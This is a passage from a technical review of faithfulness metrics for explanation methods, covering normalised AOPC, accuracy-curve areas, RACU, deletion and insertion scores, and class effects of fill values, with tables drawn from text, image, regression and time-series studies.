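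For a text of N words, the two searches need about B × N² runs of the model, compared with N for an ordinary AOPC. With a beam size B of 5, a 100-token text took about a minute on an A100 GPU, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes. A thousand 512-token texts would take about a week, but the limits can be reused for every explanation method tested on the same model and data.

A beam of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG-News, a collection of news articles, which required 1,000. With a beam that size, the formula gives about 1.4 million runs for an article of the median length, 37 words. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in these articles affect the prediction only when several are removed together. Such words would be hard for a narrow search to find. In the redundant model, removing any single word first has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing "awful"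 over "film" at that step.

The limits found by beam search never lie outside the true limits, because each comes from a real ranking, but they can lie inside them. If the upper limit it finds is too low, scores come out too high. On the short Yelp reviews, the approximate comprehensiveness scores were equal to the exact ones or up to .04 higher.

### Results for twelve language models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public models based on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT or GPT-2. Six were trained on sentiment data, with one BERT and one RoBERTa model each for Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and SST-2. Three were trained on AG-News and three on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI. The eight explanation methods were attention from the last layer, DecompX, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares activations with those for a reference input), LIME, a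 version of SHAP, and occlusion. The main tests used 1,000 texts per dataset, or 400 for SST-2.

The limits varied widely between models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable AOPC was around .8 for the BERT trained on Yelp but around .3 for the RoBERTa trained on IMDB. A score of .25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa but mediocre for the BERT.

The next table gives the comprehensiveness of DecompX on these short reviews for the six sentiment models, in order of raw score.

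| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw AOPC | .61 | .51 | .43 | .32 | .23 | .22 |
| Exact NAOPC | .69 | .84 | .64 | .64 | .61 | .62 |

Normalisation reverses the order of the first two models. It also brings the last four, whose raw scores differ by a factor of two, to within .03 of one another. Most of the difference in those four raw scores came from differences in the scores each model could attain.

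Normalisation hardly changed the order of methods within a model. Among the four methods with published scores on these reviews, only attention and integrated gradients switched order, and only in one model. Attention scored .14 and integrated gradients .13 before normalisation, and they scored .31 and .35 afterwards.

For the longer texts, the paper reports Kendall rank correlations between raw and normalised rankings. A correlation of 1 means no pair changed order. Without ties, the share of pairs that changed order is (1 − correlation)/2.

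| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | .87 | .47 | .97 | .97 |
| SST-2 | .89 | .43 | .90 | .92 |
| IMDB | .93 | .72 | .99 | .97 |
| SNLI | .71 | 1.00 | .81 | .86 |
| AG-News | .25 | .67 | .90 | .83 |

Rankings of models changed more than rankings of methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was sufficiency on SNLI, where no models changed places but some methods did.

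It is less clear how much the changes matter. On the three sentiment datasets, the comprehensiveness correlations imply that at most one pair of models in 15 changed order. For sufficiency, 14 to 29 percent of pairs changed order, but many of those scores are close to zero. On Yelp, DecompX has a sufficiency between −.01 and .05 for all six models before normalisation and between .01 and .05 after it, so a change in their order has little practical meaning. The SNLI and AG-News rankings contain only three models each, so a change in the order of one pair lowers the correlation from 1 to .33.

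Edin and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger on short texts because models use only a small part of a long text, so most removals change nothing and the limits of different models move closer together. In a 100-word review with three redundant words, a perfect explanation gets an AOPC of .98, compared with .60 in the five-word review.

Some differences between models remain after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX scored .63 for a BERT model and .29 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Normalisation raised the scores to .75 and .44, narrowing the gap only from .34 to .31. The RoBERTa model scored low with every method. Edin and colleagues suspect that it combines words in ways that violate the assumptions behind explanation methods, such as that each word contributes independently, but they did not test this.

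The normalised AOPC study recommends normalising whenever a comparison involves more than one model, including copies of the same network trained from different random seeds. Its experiments included no such copies, so the size of the effect between seeds is unknown.

### From AOPC to accuracy curves

The same problem affects the area under an accuracy curve. Let a₀ be the accuracy on intact inputs and aₙ the accuracy when everything has been replaced. Then:

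Area = aₙ + (a₀ − aₙ) × S

S is the area under the same curve after rescaling it to start at 1 and end at 0. The raw area depends on the starting accuracy, the final accuracy and S. The explanation affects only S, but S also depends on how much redundant evidence the model can use. Using a single random baseline for several networks, as in the 2020 text study, doesn't account for differences in their starting accuracy, final accuracy or ability to use redundant evidence.

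*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) shows how much scores can vary between models when the explanation stays the same. The study kept only the words human annotators had highlighted and measured how well they preserved each model's prediction. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but on five of six datasets the highlighted words preserved its predictions less well than those of logistic regression or a random forest. The raw scores cannot show whether RoBERTa relied more on other words or was more sensitive to losing them.

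Raw areas are enough to find the best explanation method for one model, because the starting accuracy, final accuracy and redundancy are the same for every method. But they can't be used to tell which of several models has the most faithful explanations.

*What is relevant in a text document?* gave this warning in 2017 and added that a shared external classifier would not solve the problem, since the effect of removing words varies between classifiers. It proposed a score that doesn't require removing words. Each document's words are weighted by their saliency scores and combined into a summary vector, and the score measures how well a nearest-neighbour classifier can recover the topic from these vectors. By this measure, a convolutional network was more explainable than a linear classifier of almost equal accuracy (80.19% and 80.10%). But the score is higher when the heavily weighted words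 reveal the topic, so it measures informativeness rather than faithfulness.

### The relative area between curves

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) proposed a cheaper normalisation, the relative area between curves (RACU). It compares the explanation with random scores and with an ideal explanation that brings accuracy down to its final level immediately. For thresholds from 0 to 1:

RACU = (random area − explanation's area) / (random area − aₙ)

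A RACU of 0 means the explanation is no better than random, and a negative value means it is worse. The numerator alone is the unnormalised area between curves (ACU). RACU needs only a random curve for each model, which takes far fewer runs than a search for the limits.

No explanation can quite reach the ideal, because the first point on the curve is always the accuracy on intact inputs. At the other end of the scale, some explanations score above 100%. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) report both versions for a RoBERTa model trained to handle masked text, recalculating the saliency scores after each 10% step. The table shows RACU on SST-2 for three methods, with and without the sign of the scores.

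| Method | Sign ignored | Sign kept |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 23.5% | −12.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3% | 105.6% |
| Removing one token at a time | 54.9% | 171.3% |

Signed scores can exceed 100% because masking only the words that support a label can push the model to the opposite label, which drops accuracy below its level for fully masked text. A beam search for the best ranking reached 187.3%. Madsen and colleagues therefore consider RACU a true percentage scale only for unsigned scores.

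Keeping the sign helps two methods greatly but harms input-times-gradient. Like the DecompX results, this is evidence against the idea that signed scores are generally worse, which the 2020 table seemed to support.

### One example under each normalisation

Suppose half of a test set consists of negative five-word reviews containing "awful", "dull" and "pointless", and the other half consists of positive reviews with none of these words. Each model labels a review positive unless it detects evidence that the review is negative. The single-word and redundant models work as before. A third, weak model also uses only "awful", but detects it in just 40 percent of the negative reviews. The explanations of the single-word and weak models rank "awful" second, and the redundant model's explanation is perfect.

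| | Single-word | Weak | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 1.00 | .70 | 1.00 |
| Final accuracy | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| Random area | .75 | .60 | .90 |
| Lowest attainable area | .55 | .52 | .75 |
| Highest attainable area | .95 | .68 | .95 |
| **Explanation's raw area (lower is better)** | .65 | .56 | .75 |
| **Rescaled by first and last accuracy (lower is better)** | .30 | .30 | .50 |
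| **RACU (higher is better)** | 40% | 40% | 38% |
| **Position between the limits (higher is better)** | .75 | .75 | 1.00 |

The perfect explanation ranks last by raw area, while the weak model's explanation seems best only because that model had little accuracy to lose.

Rescaling by the first and last accuracy gives S. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* similarly corrects probabilities by dividing the drop by the difference between the outputs for the full text and an empty text. Rescaling gives the single-word and weak models the same score, as it should, but still penalises the redundant model.

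RACU partly corrects for redundancy. Random removal also takes longer to affect the redundant model, so that model's random area is larger, which improves its explanation's score. The explanation still ranks just below two flawed ones because RACU's ideal is a drop at the first step, which no ranking can produce in this model.

The last row normalises the area as NAOPC does, using (highest − area) / (highest − lowest). With steps of one word each, this matches a normalised accuracy-based AOPC, because all rankings share the first and last points. The normalised area is the only score in the table that puts the perfect explanation first.

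For accuracy, the limits (the highest and lowest areas) have to be averaged over the test set before the division. A positive review in this example keeps its correct label under every ranking, so its limits are equal and normalising its score separately would mean dividing zero by zero. With probabilities, the limits are rarely exactly equal, but an input whose limits are .01 apart influences the average NAOPC as much as one whose limits are .80 apart.

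Any flaw in the way words are removed also affects the limits. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced words with the token that marks the end of a text. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency were then similar. They suspect this is because an end-of-text token in the middle of a sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces. If so, the upper limit describes the ranking that disrupts the model fastest, which may not be the ranking that best reflects how the model processes an intact text.

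## Images: deletion and insertion scores compared with the accuracy area

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores, which track the probability of one class instead of accuracy. They wanted a test that needs no human annotation, because a network may rely on parts of an image that a person would not mark, such as the road beneath a car.

### How the two scores work

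The deletion score for one image takes four steps:

1. Record the network's probability for the class it predicts.
2. Replace the N pixels with the highest saliency scores by a constant value, and record the probability of the same class again.
3. Continue with the next N pixels until nothing of the original is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and take the area. Lower is better.

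The insertion score runs the other way:

1. Blur the whole image heavily and record the probability of the class.
2. Restore the N highest-scoring pixels to their original values and record the probability again.
3. Continue until the image is complete.
4. Take the area under this curve. Higher is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion because the outline of pixels added to a plain canvas can mislead the network. An oval patch, for example, can look like a balloon. Blurring produces fewer sharp edges, and it gave every method a higher insertion score. They did not use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains.

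Their own explanation method, RISE, hides random parts of an image thousands of times. A pixel gets a high score if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. They compared it with three other methods on ImageNet photographs, using two networks:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | .108 | .727 | .098 | .666 |
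| LIME | .122 | .694 | .101 | .617 |
| GradCAM | .123 | .677 | .109 | .615 |
| Sliding window | .142 | .662 | .116 | .592 |

All four columns put the methods in the same order. Later comparisons are less tidy.

### Probability or a right answer

| | Deletion and insertion | Accuracy area |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the curve | probability of one class | share of correct labels |
| Calculated for | each image, then averaged | the whole test set |
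| Class | usually the predicted one | the true one |
| Number of steps | often hundreds | often about ten |

The main difference is the height of the curve. Suppose a classifier tells albatrosses from gulls, and two explanations, C and D, rank the pixels of one albatross photograph:

| Share removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with C | .99 | .55 | .54 | .52 | .30 | .01 | .48 |
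| Probability with D | .99 | .98 | .96 | .90 | .30 | .01 | .73 |
| Right (1) or wrong (0), both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | .70 |

Removing C's top 20 percent lowers the probability from .99 to .55, but the answer is still "albatross". The deletion score reflects the drop and is clearly better for C. The accuracy area is the same for both.

Over a large test set, accuracy reflects some of the probability changes that it misses on a single image. A removal that lowers the class probability from .99 to .55 on one image will probably lower it from .70 to below .50 on a less certain image, which changes the label. Accuracy is very coarse on a single image: with 11 thresholds, if the image is classified correctly at first and changes label at most once, the area can take only 11 values.

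Probability has the opposite weakness, because it depends on how confident the network is. A common correction for overconfidence divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This never changes which class ranks first, so every accuracy curve stays the same, but it can reverse the order of two deletion scores. The next table shows two other explanations, E and F, before and after dividing the raw outputs of a two-class network by 2.

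| Share removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, original | .99 | .90 | .10 | .10 | .10 | .01 | .34 |
| F, original | .99 | .64 | .64 | .01 | .01 | .01 | .36 |
| E, corrected | .91 | .75 | .25 | .25 | .25 | .09 | .40 |
| F, corrected | .91 | .57 | .57 | .09 | .09 | .09 | .37 |

E has the better deletion score before the correction, and F has the better score afterward. The accuracy areas stay at .30 for E and .50 for F. Some researchers divide each curve by its highest value, but that would not prevent the reversal, because both curves start at the same height.

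In the RISE results, insertion scores are better on ResNet50, but all four methods have lower, and therefore better, deletion scores on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues nonetheless describe the scores as better for ResNet50, the more accurate network. Confidence may also explain why the two metrics favour different networks. If VGG16 gives lower probabilities, both of its areas will be smaller, which improves its deletion scores and worsens its insertion scores.

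Whether a score uses the predicted or the true class matters for misclassified images. A deletion score for the predicted class can test an explanation of a mistake, whereas images that the network gets wrong from the start contribute little to the accuracy area. The effect on rankings may be small. *Learn to Rank* reports deletion and insertion scores for both classes on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Switching from the predicted to the true class leaves the deletion order of ten methods unchanged and swaps one pair in the insertion order, apart from a tie.

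Papers that use the names "deletion" and "insertion" differ in what they plot on the vertical axis. *TimeREISE* (2022) uses them for areas under accuracy curves on time series. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) uses them for curves of similarity between the original detection and the network's output on the altered image.

### Insertion as deletion in reverse

With one shared fill value and removal to 100 percent, insertion needs no separate run, because adding the most relevant pixels to a blank image is equivalent to removing the least relevant ones from the original. For N pixels,

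I(k) = L(N − k)

where I(k) is the probability after inserting the k most relevant pixels, and L(N − k) is the probability after deleting the N − k least relevant ones. Reading a curve backwards does not change its area, so the insertion score equals the area under the least-relevant-first deletion curve.

Using grey for deletion and blur for insertion breaks this equality, because the missing pixels are then grey in one image and blurred in the other. It also changes the gap between the two scores. The results in *Learn to Rank* for TIS, a method that removes sets of patches from a vision transformer's input, show by how much:

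| Fill for deletion | Fill for insertion | Deletion | Insertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | .121 | .598 | .477 |
| Blur | Blur | .173 | .688 | .516 |
| Black | Blur | .121 | .688 | .568 |

The mixed version takes the more flattering value of each score.

In *POLY-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. They used a blurred fill for both scores and changed 224 pixels at a time, in 224 steps per photograph. Because the fill is the same, the combined score is the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, much like the degradation score that Baer and colleagues used for time series.

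A shared fill also means that random saliency scores have an expected combined score of zero. The reverse of a random order is another random order, so the expected insertion and deletion areas are equal. With different fills they are no longer equal, and a positive difference may only mean that blur preserves more of the image than grey.

A good result on one part of the combined score can make up for a bad result on the other. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, GradCAM has a better insertion score than the new explainer in *Learn to Rank* (.627 against .591) but a much worse deletion score (.275 against .174). The new explainer has the better combined score, .417 to .352. Researchers should therefore report both parts.

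Englebert and colleagues call looking at the saliency maps the gold standard and warn that the scores should never replace it. This conflicts with the reason Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the scores, which was that a map can look wrong to a person and still describe the network correctly.

### Do the scores rank methods alike?

*Learn to Rank* gives the clearest comparison of probability and accuracy, measuring both on the same altered versions of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. It removes pixels in each order and averages the results over black, grey and blurred fills. It compares two versions of its own explainer with eight existing methods on the two vision transformers and with five on ConvNeXt.

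The table shows how many pairs of methods change order when one measure replaces another. These counts come from the published areas for the predicted class, and ties do not count as changes.

| Network | Pairs of methods | Probability to accuracy, most relevant first | Probability to accuracy, least relevant first | Deletion to insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 45 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
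| ConvNeXt | 21 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Replacing probability with accuracy hardly matters here, but the removal order often does. For example, on ViT-B/32, the method MDA ranks seventh of ten on deletion and third on insertion.

Wu and colleagues found much less agreement. They compared four measures using ten explanation methods, three vision transformers and three sets of images, and the average rank correlation among the measures was only .48. Three of the measures remove the most relevant pixels first. These are the accuracy area, AOPC and a log-odds score, which measures changes in probability on a logarithmic scale. The fourth removes the least relevant pixels first.

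The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues correlated scores for single images, where the accuracy area takes few values and produces many ties, while the counts above compare averages over a very large test set. Their figure of .48 also includes a fourth measure, which removes the least relevant parts of the image first. Integrated gradients came last on that measure but ranked best on the accuracy area, AOPC and log-odds, which all remove the most relevant parts first.

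Agreement between measures doesn't show that any of them is valid. In the same study, random saliency scores did about as well as some advanced methods on all the existing measures, and sometimes better.

The shape of the saliency map may explain the split between deletion and insertion. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better on deletion, which begins close to the original image, while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add useful secondary information to an almost empty image. *TimeREISE* reports that noisy, spiky maps from gradient methods suit insertion on time series. This seems to conflict with the image result, although spikes scattered along a whole series may work like a spread-out map.

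*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) considers insertion the less relevant score because it depends heavily on the first few steps, when the images are mostly blank. *Making Sense of Dependence* also prefers deletion. Neither paper is neutral, since both propose methods that compare less well with RISE on insertion than on deletion. In the 2021 study, RISE has an insertion score of .546 on the first of four networks, against .370 for the better version of the new method. Occlusion has a lower insertion score than random saliency scores on three of the four networks.

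Hama and colleagues give a reason to keep both tests, which is that they measure different things and can give different results that are both correct. An attacker may be able to change a network's answer by altering only a few pixels, but making a blurred image recognisable again takes many. A deletion test that uses the attacker's image as its fill would therefore suggest that the prediction depends on few pixels, while an insertion test that starts from a blurred image would suggest that it depends on many.

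### Accuracy areas for face recognition

Face recognition has no fixed list of classes whose probabilities a researcher could plot. A verification system measures how similar two face images are and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) therefore put accuracy on the vertical axis of the deletion and insertion curves. They mask the same percentage of every image in the test set, measure the share of pairs that the system judges correctly, and compute the area under the curve. For identification, where the system searches a gallery for a person, they plot how often the right person is among the top results.

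Lu and colleagues compared nine methods for highlighting what two matching faces have in common. On LFW, a standard set of face pairs, deletion and insertion scores rank all nine identically. On a version with different poses, LIME is sixth on deletion and fourth on insertion. On a version with different ages, RISE is sixth on deletion and third on insertion. Their own method, CorrRISE, comes first on all three sets by both scores, but its insertion lead on LFW is only 87.15 to 87.13 percent, a difference of one pair in 5,000 when averaged over the curve.

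CorrRISE does far worse at showing why two faces differ. Lu and colleagues tested four methods on non-matching pairs, and CorrRISE ranked last on both deletion and insertion scores across all three datasets. On LFW, its deletion score is 79.64 percent, compared with 44.99 percent for the best method.

These figures are hard to interpret. On non-matching pairs, accuracy falls only when the system starts to accept two different people as the same person. Lu and colleagues note elsewhere that a system may match two unrelated faces if both are masked. A low deletion score could therefore mean either that the explanation found the real differences or that the masks made the two images look alike.

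### What the pixel order leaves out

Deletion, insertion and the accuracy area use only the order of the saliency scores. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) took the saliency map for a photograph of a bird and stretched the differences between its scores without changing the order of the scores. The highlighted area shrank from a broad patch to a small spot, but the deletion and insertion scores stayed the same. A person looking at the two maps would draw quite different conclusions about what the network used.

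They proposed three measures to fill this gap. Sparsity is the highest saliency score divided by the mean, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a map with a narrow focus gets a high value. Its calculation does not use the network's output. Deletion correlation compares each region's saliency score with the drop in the class score when that region disappears. Insertion correlation does the same for the rise as each region reappears. A correlation of 1 would mean that the size of the change in the class score increases linearly with the region's saliency score.

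On images of 200 bird species, six explanation methods for ResNet50 had deletion correlations between .31 and .57. Their insertion correlations were all slightly negative, from −.12 to −.04, so a region's saliency score was almost unrelated to the effect of restoring that region. RISE had the highest deletion correlation but ranked fourth on the deletion score. The deletion and insertion scores ranked 5 of the 15 pairs of methods in opposite orders.

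Gomez and colleagues stress that low correlations do not make an explanation bad, since nobody designed these methods for that purpose. Redundancy can also lower the correlation, because when two parts are interchangeable, removing the first has no effect and removing the second has a large one.

### The two tests for regression models

Hama and colleagues extended both tests to models that predict a number, such as a house price. They replace the inputs one at a time with those of a reference point, which can be another real house. Their insertion test starts with the replacements that should raise the prediction most, and their deletion test starts with those that should lower it most. They then measure the area between each curve and the straight line joining its end points, above the line for insertion and below it for deletion. A larger area is better in both tests.

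Hama and colleagues also calculated how far interactions move the average random curve away from the straight line. An interaction is the extra effect of replacing several inputs together, beyond what their separate effects and smaller interactions explain, and it appears on the curve only after the last of those inputs changes. For n inputs and steps of width 1, the average area above the line is:

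((n + 1)/2) × Σ Δᵤ × (1 − |u|)/(|u| + 1)

The sum covers every non-empty set u of inputs, where |u| is the number of inputs in u and Δᵤ is the effect of u. Single inputs contribute nothing. A pair contributes −(n + 1)/6 times its interaction, so a positive interaction lowers random curves relative to the line.

Interactions can also keep a theoretically well-founded explanation from getting the best score. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, divide an interaction equally among its inputs. Suppose that replacing inputs 1, 2 and 3 separately adds 3, 2 and 1 to a prediction of 0, but replacing 1 and 2 together adds 1.5 less than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley values are then 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which gives the order 1, 2, 3.

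| Order | After first | After second | After third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 11.5 |

The second order has the better insertion score because it delays the negative interaction. Hama and colleagues do not regard this as an error in either measure. Shapley values average an input's effect over many combinations of other inputs, while an insertion curve follows one sequence. For logistic regression, the Shapley order is always best.

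In a comparison of six methods on 391 houses in Bangalore, kernel SHAP had a larger average insertion area than integrated gradients, .628 against .572, and the standard error of the difference was only .007. Their deletion areas were practically equal, .423 against .422. The plain gradient was worse than random on both tests.

The choice of reference point can determine whether the insertion and deletion tests agree. Hama and colleagues correlated the insertion and deletion areas of Kernel SHAP explanations for 2,000 particle collisions. The correlation was .82 when the reference was a similar collision with a very different prediction, .59 when it was the average collision, and −.28 when it was a random one. This is partly because the model predicts a mass, which cannot fall below zero but can rise a long way, so insertion can raise the prediction further than deletion can lower it.

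### Training an explainer on the scores

Zhou and Shah search for the best-scoring ranking for each input. A researcher can instead train a network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion. In 2023, *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* used versions of both scores as training terms. AHA, the explainer published in *Learn to Rank* in April 2026, learns directly from the two scores.

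The deletion score is hard to train on directly because it depends on sorting pixels by saliency. A tiny change in saliency usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally swaps two pixels, so the score has no useful gradient. AHA replaces the strict order with a soft one, in which a region can belong partly to several ranks. This makes the removal masks partly transparent, so small changes in saliency have small effects on the score. Training minimises the deletion score minus the insertion score, plus a small penalty for isolated peaks. It removes square regions of varying size instead of single pixels, which makes it harder for the explainer to exploit pixel patterns that merely disrupt the network's output.

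The study's versions were trained with 4 to 32 removal steps, and quality improved little beyond 16. Using 8 steps instead of 16 cut training time from about 4.5 hours to 2, with a small loss in quality.

Once trained, AHA needs only an image and a class to produce a map, which takes .016 seconds. MDA, which searches for the best order separately for every image, takes 13.6 seconds on the same vision transformer. AHA can also take a few more training steps on the image it is explaining. Three steps improve deletion from .138 to .122 and insertion from .611 to .649. These gains show that the optimisation works, but they are weak evidence of a better explanation because the same scores guided the extra steps.

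Other measures provide a more independent check. The next table uses 5,000 images that the network classified with high confidence, and higher scores are better in every column. ROAD estimates removed regions from their surroundings and adds noise. MAS also accounts for the size of the saliency scores.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | .565 | .543 | .230 |
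| MDA | .624 | .498 | .497 |
| AHA | .716 | .555 | .471 |

AHA's lead over TIS shrinks from .151 on the first measure to .012 under ROAD. MDA does better than TIS on the first measure, which uses the fill values from MDA's own test procedure, but worse under ROAD. MDA also does worse in the study's average over three fill values on the full set of 50,000 images (.456 against .496 for TIS). The scales are not directly comparable, but the changes in ranking suggest that part of an optimised method's advantage is specific to the score and settings used.

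Replacing probability with accuracy had a similar effect on ConvNeXt, where three pairs of methods changed order. In all three, AHA, which was trained on probability, fell behind a method it had beaten. On ViT-B/32, however, the only change in order favoured AHA.

A high score may also reflect general knowledge about images. An AHA explainer trained for ViT-B/32 scored .650 on insertion minus deletion when it explained ViT-B/16, better than MDA and TIS, which both examined ViT-B/16 itself. The explainer had presumably learned which parts of an object networks tend to use, so its score partly measured informativeness.

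The study also tested AHA on a network with a known shortcut: ViT-B/16, retrained on photographs in which every picture of sunglasses contained a small white circle. The retrained network recognised all sunglasses pictures that had the circle. An explainer trained on the original network highlighted the usual features of the class and did not highlight the circle. Over five more training steps with the retrained network, the highlight moved to the circle. The evidence is example images rather than a score, but the correct answer was known in advance and did not come from the training objective.

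## Replacement values: why the same curve can differ by class

On photographs, changing the fill from black to blur raised both the deletion and the insertion score of the same method. On several standard time series datasets, Baer and colleagues found that a fill value can also affect classes differently, so the curve drops for one class and stays flat for another. The area under the accuracy curve doesn't show this difference because it averages over the classes.

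### How a fill value can support a prediction

Suppose a network labels engine recordings "faulty" if they contain an irregular vibration and "healthy" otherwise. Replacing a stretch of a recording with zeros, the recordings' mean, makes that stretch flat. If an explanation of a faulty recording ranks the vibration first, the zeros remove it and the label changes to "healthy". In a healthy recording, the zeros add no irregular vibration, so the label stays "healthy". The curve for healthy recordings is therefore flat whichever points an explanation ranks first, and a perfect explanation scores no better than a random one.

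Once a constant fill has replaced every recording completely, the network gives them all the same label. With two classes, accuracy is then 1 for one class and 0 for the other. A researcher can find out which class the fill favours by running the network on an input that contains only the fill value.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) had already warned that a zero could itself indicate an anomaly.

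### The class-adjusted degradation score

Baer and colleagues used four datasets. FordA and FordB contain engine recordings, Wafer is an anomaly-detection dataset in which 89% of the test series belong to one class, and ElectricDevices has seven classes. They trained a ResNet and an InceptionTime network, both convolutional, on each dataset and drew 300 test series per class. They tested five explanation methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), GradientSHAP and occlusion. They replaced time steps in increments of 2% and stopped at 50%.

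The degradation score (DS) of a series is the average gap between its least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first probability curves. Unlike the Decaying Degradation Score, it gives every step the same weight. The class-adjusted score subtracts a penalty from the average DS of all the series:

Adjusted score = average DS − α × Δ

With two classes, Δ is half the absolute difference between the class averages, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the penalty. If one class has a DS of 1 and the other 0, the average is .5, which looks moderately good. With α = 1, the penalty is also .5, so the adjusted score is 0.

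With α = 1 and two classes of equal size, the adjusted score is always the lower of the two class averages. The higher one is therefore twice the overall average minus the adjusted score. The table uses this to recover both class averages for occlusion, under the fill value that gave it the highest overall average:

| Dataset and network | Fill value | Average | Stronger class | Weaker class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
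| FordA, ResNet | Zero | .130 | .255 | .005 |
| FordA, InceptionTime | Zero | .205 | .411 | −.001 |
| FordB, ResNet | Neighbourhood mean | .062 | .114 | .010 |
| FordB, InceptionTime | Gaussian noise | .182 | .338 | .026 |
| Wafer, ResNet | Neighbourhood mean | .329 | .620 | .038 |
| Wafer, InceptionTime | Zero | .278 | .540 | .016 |

The neighbourhood mean is the average of nearby values in the same series. In every row, nearly all of the average comes from one class.

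Averaged over the six dataset-network pairs, the gap between the classes for occlusion is .28 with zeros, .27 with Gaussian noise and .26 with the neighbourhood mean. It is .14 when values are inverted around the maximum, .10 when their signs are flipped and .06 with uniform noise. Baer and colleagues observe that the replacement values with the best overall scores often have the largest class gaps. This is partly because the gap is about twice the average when the weaker class stays near zero, so a high average then requires a large gap.

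On Wafer, the choice of fill can greatly change an explanation method's score. With Gaussian noise, occlusion on ResNet has an average DS of −.164, which suggests that it ranks the time steps backwards. With the neighbourhood mean, the same explanations score .329.

Baer and colleagues also tried constants from −2 to 2. On FordB with InceptionTime and occlusion, the weaker class scored .015 with zeros, .039 with a constant of .5 and −.076 with −1. The best constant varied between datasets and networks, so no single value solves the problem.

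The adjusted score works better as a warning than as a way to rank methods. On FordA, with InceptionTime and zeros as the replacement value, the plain scores are .173 for integrated gradients, .149 for GradientSHAP and .205 for occlusion, but the adjusted scores are all within .001 of zero. If the replacement value keeps one class's curve flat, every method gets the same poor result for that class. The penalty also doesn't distinguish this problem from a method that really explains one class better.

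With more than two classes, the penalty is half the average difference over all pairs of classes, which can hide a single low-scoring class. If six classes score .30 and a seventh scores 0, the average is .26 and the adjusted score is still .21. Baer and colleagues caution that, for this reason, their results for ElectricDevices may understate the effect.

### How class balance can reverse a ranking

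The accuracy area for a test set is the average of the class areas, weighted by the size of each class. Here are two explanation methods, P and Q, for the same engine network:

| Accuracy | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, faulty engines | 1.00 | .20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .14 |
| P, healthy engines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q, faulty engines | 1.00 | .80 | .40 | .20 | 0 | 0 | .38 |
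| Q, healthy engines | 1.00 | .80 | .70 | .80 | .90 | 1.00 | .84 |

If half the engines are faulty, the areas are .57 for P and .61 for Q, so P ranks first. If 20 percent are faulty, the areas are .83 for P and .75 for Q, so Q ranks first. The order changes at 40 percent, although the network, the explanations and the fill stay the same.

Averaging the two class areas with equal weights would put P first regardless of how many engines are faulty. But equal weights are also a choice, and publishing a separate curve for each class is more informative.

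Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing equal numbers from each class. Otherwise, InceptionTime's average of .278 on Wafer would have been about .48 if the stronger class were the common one, or about .07 if it were the rare one.

### Label changes in an earlier experiment

Baer and colleagues cite earlier results as a possible sign of the same effect. In *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, Schlegel and Keim (2023) compared seven explanation methods and 16 fills. They replaced more and more of the highest-scoring time steps and counted how many training series changed label at any point. According to Baer and colleagues, at most 60% of the series changed label on most datasets, whatever the fill.

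The published counts support that figure only for FordA, where the maximum is 2,088 of 3,601 series, or 58%. The maximum is 95% on FordB and over 99% on ElectricDevices.

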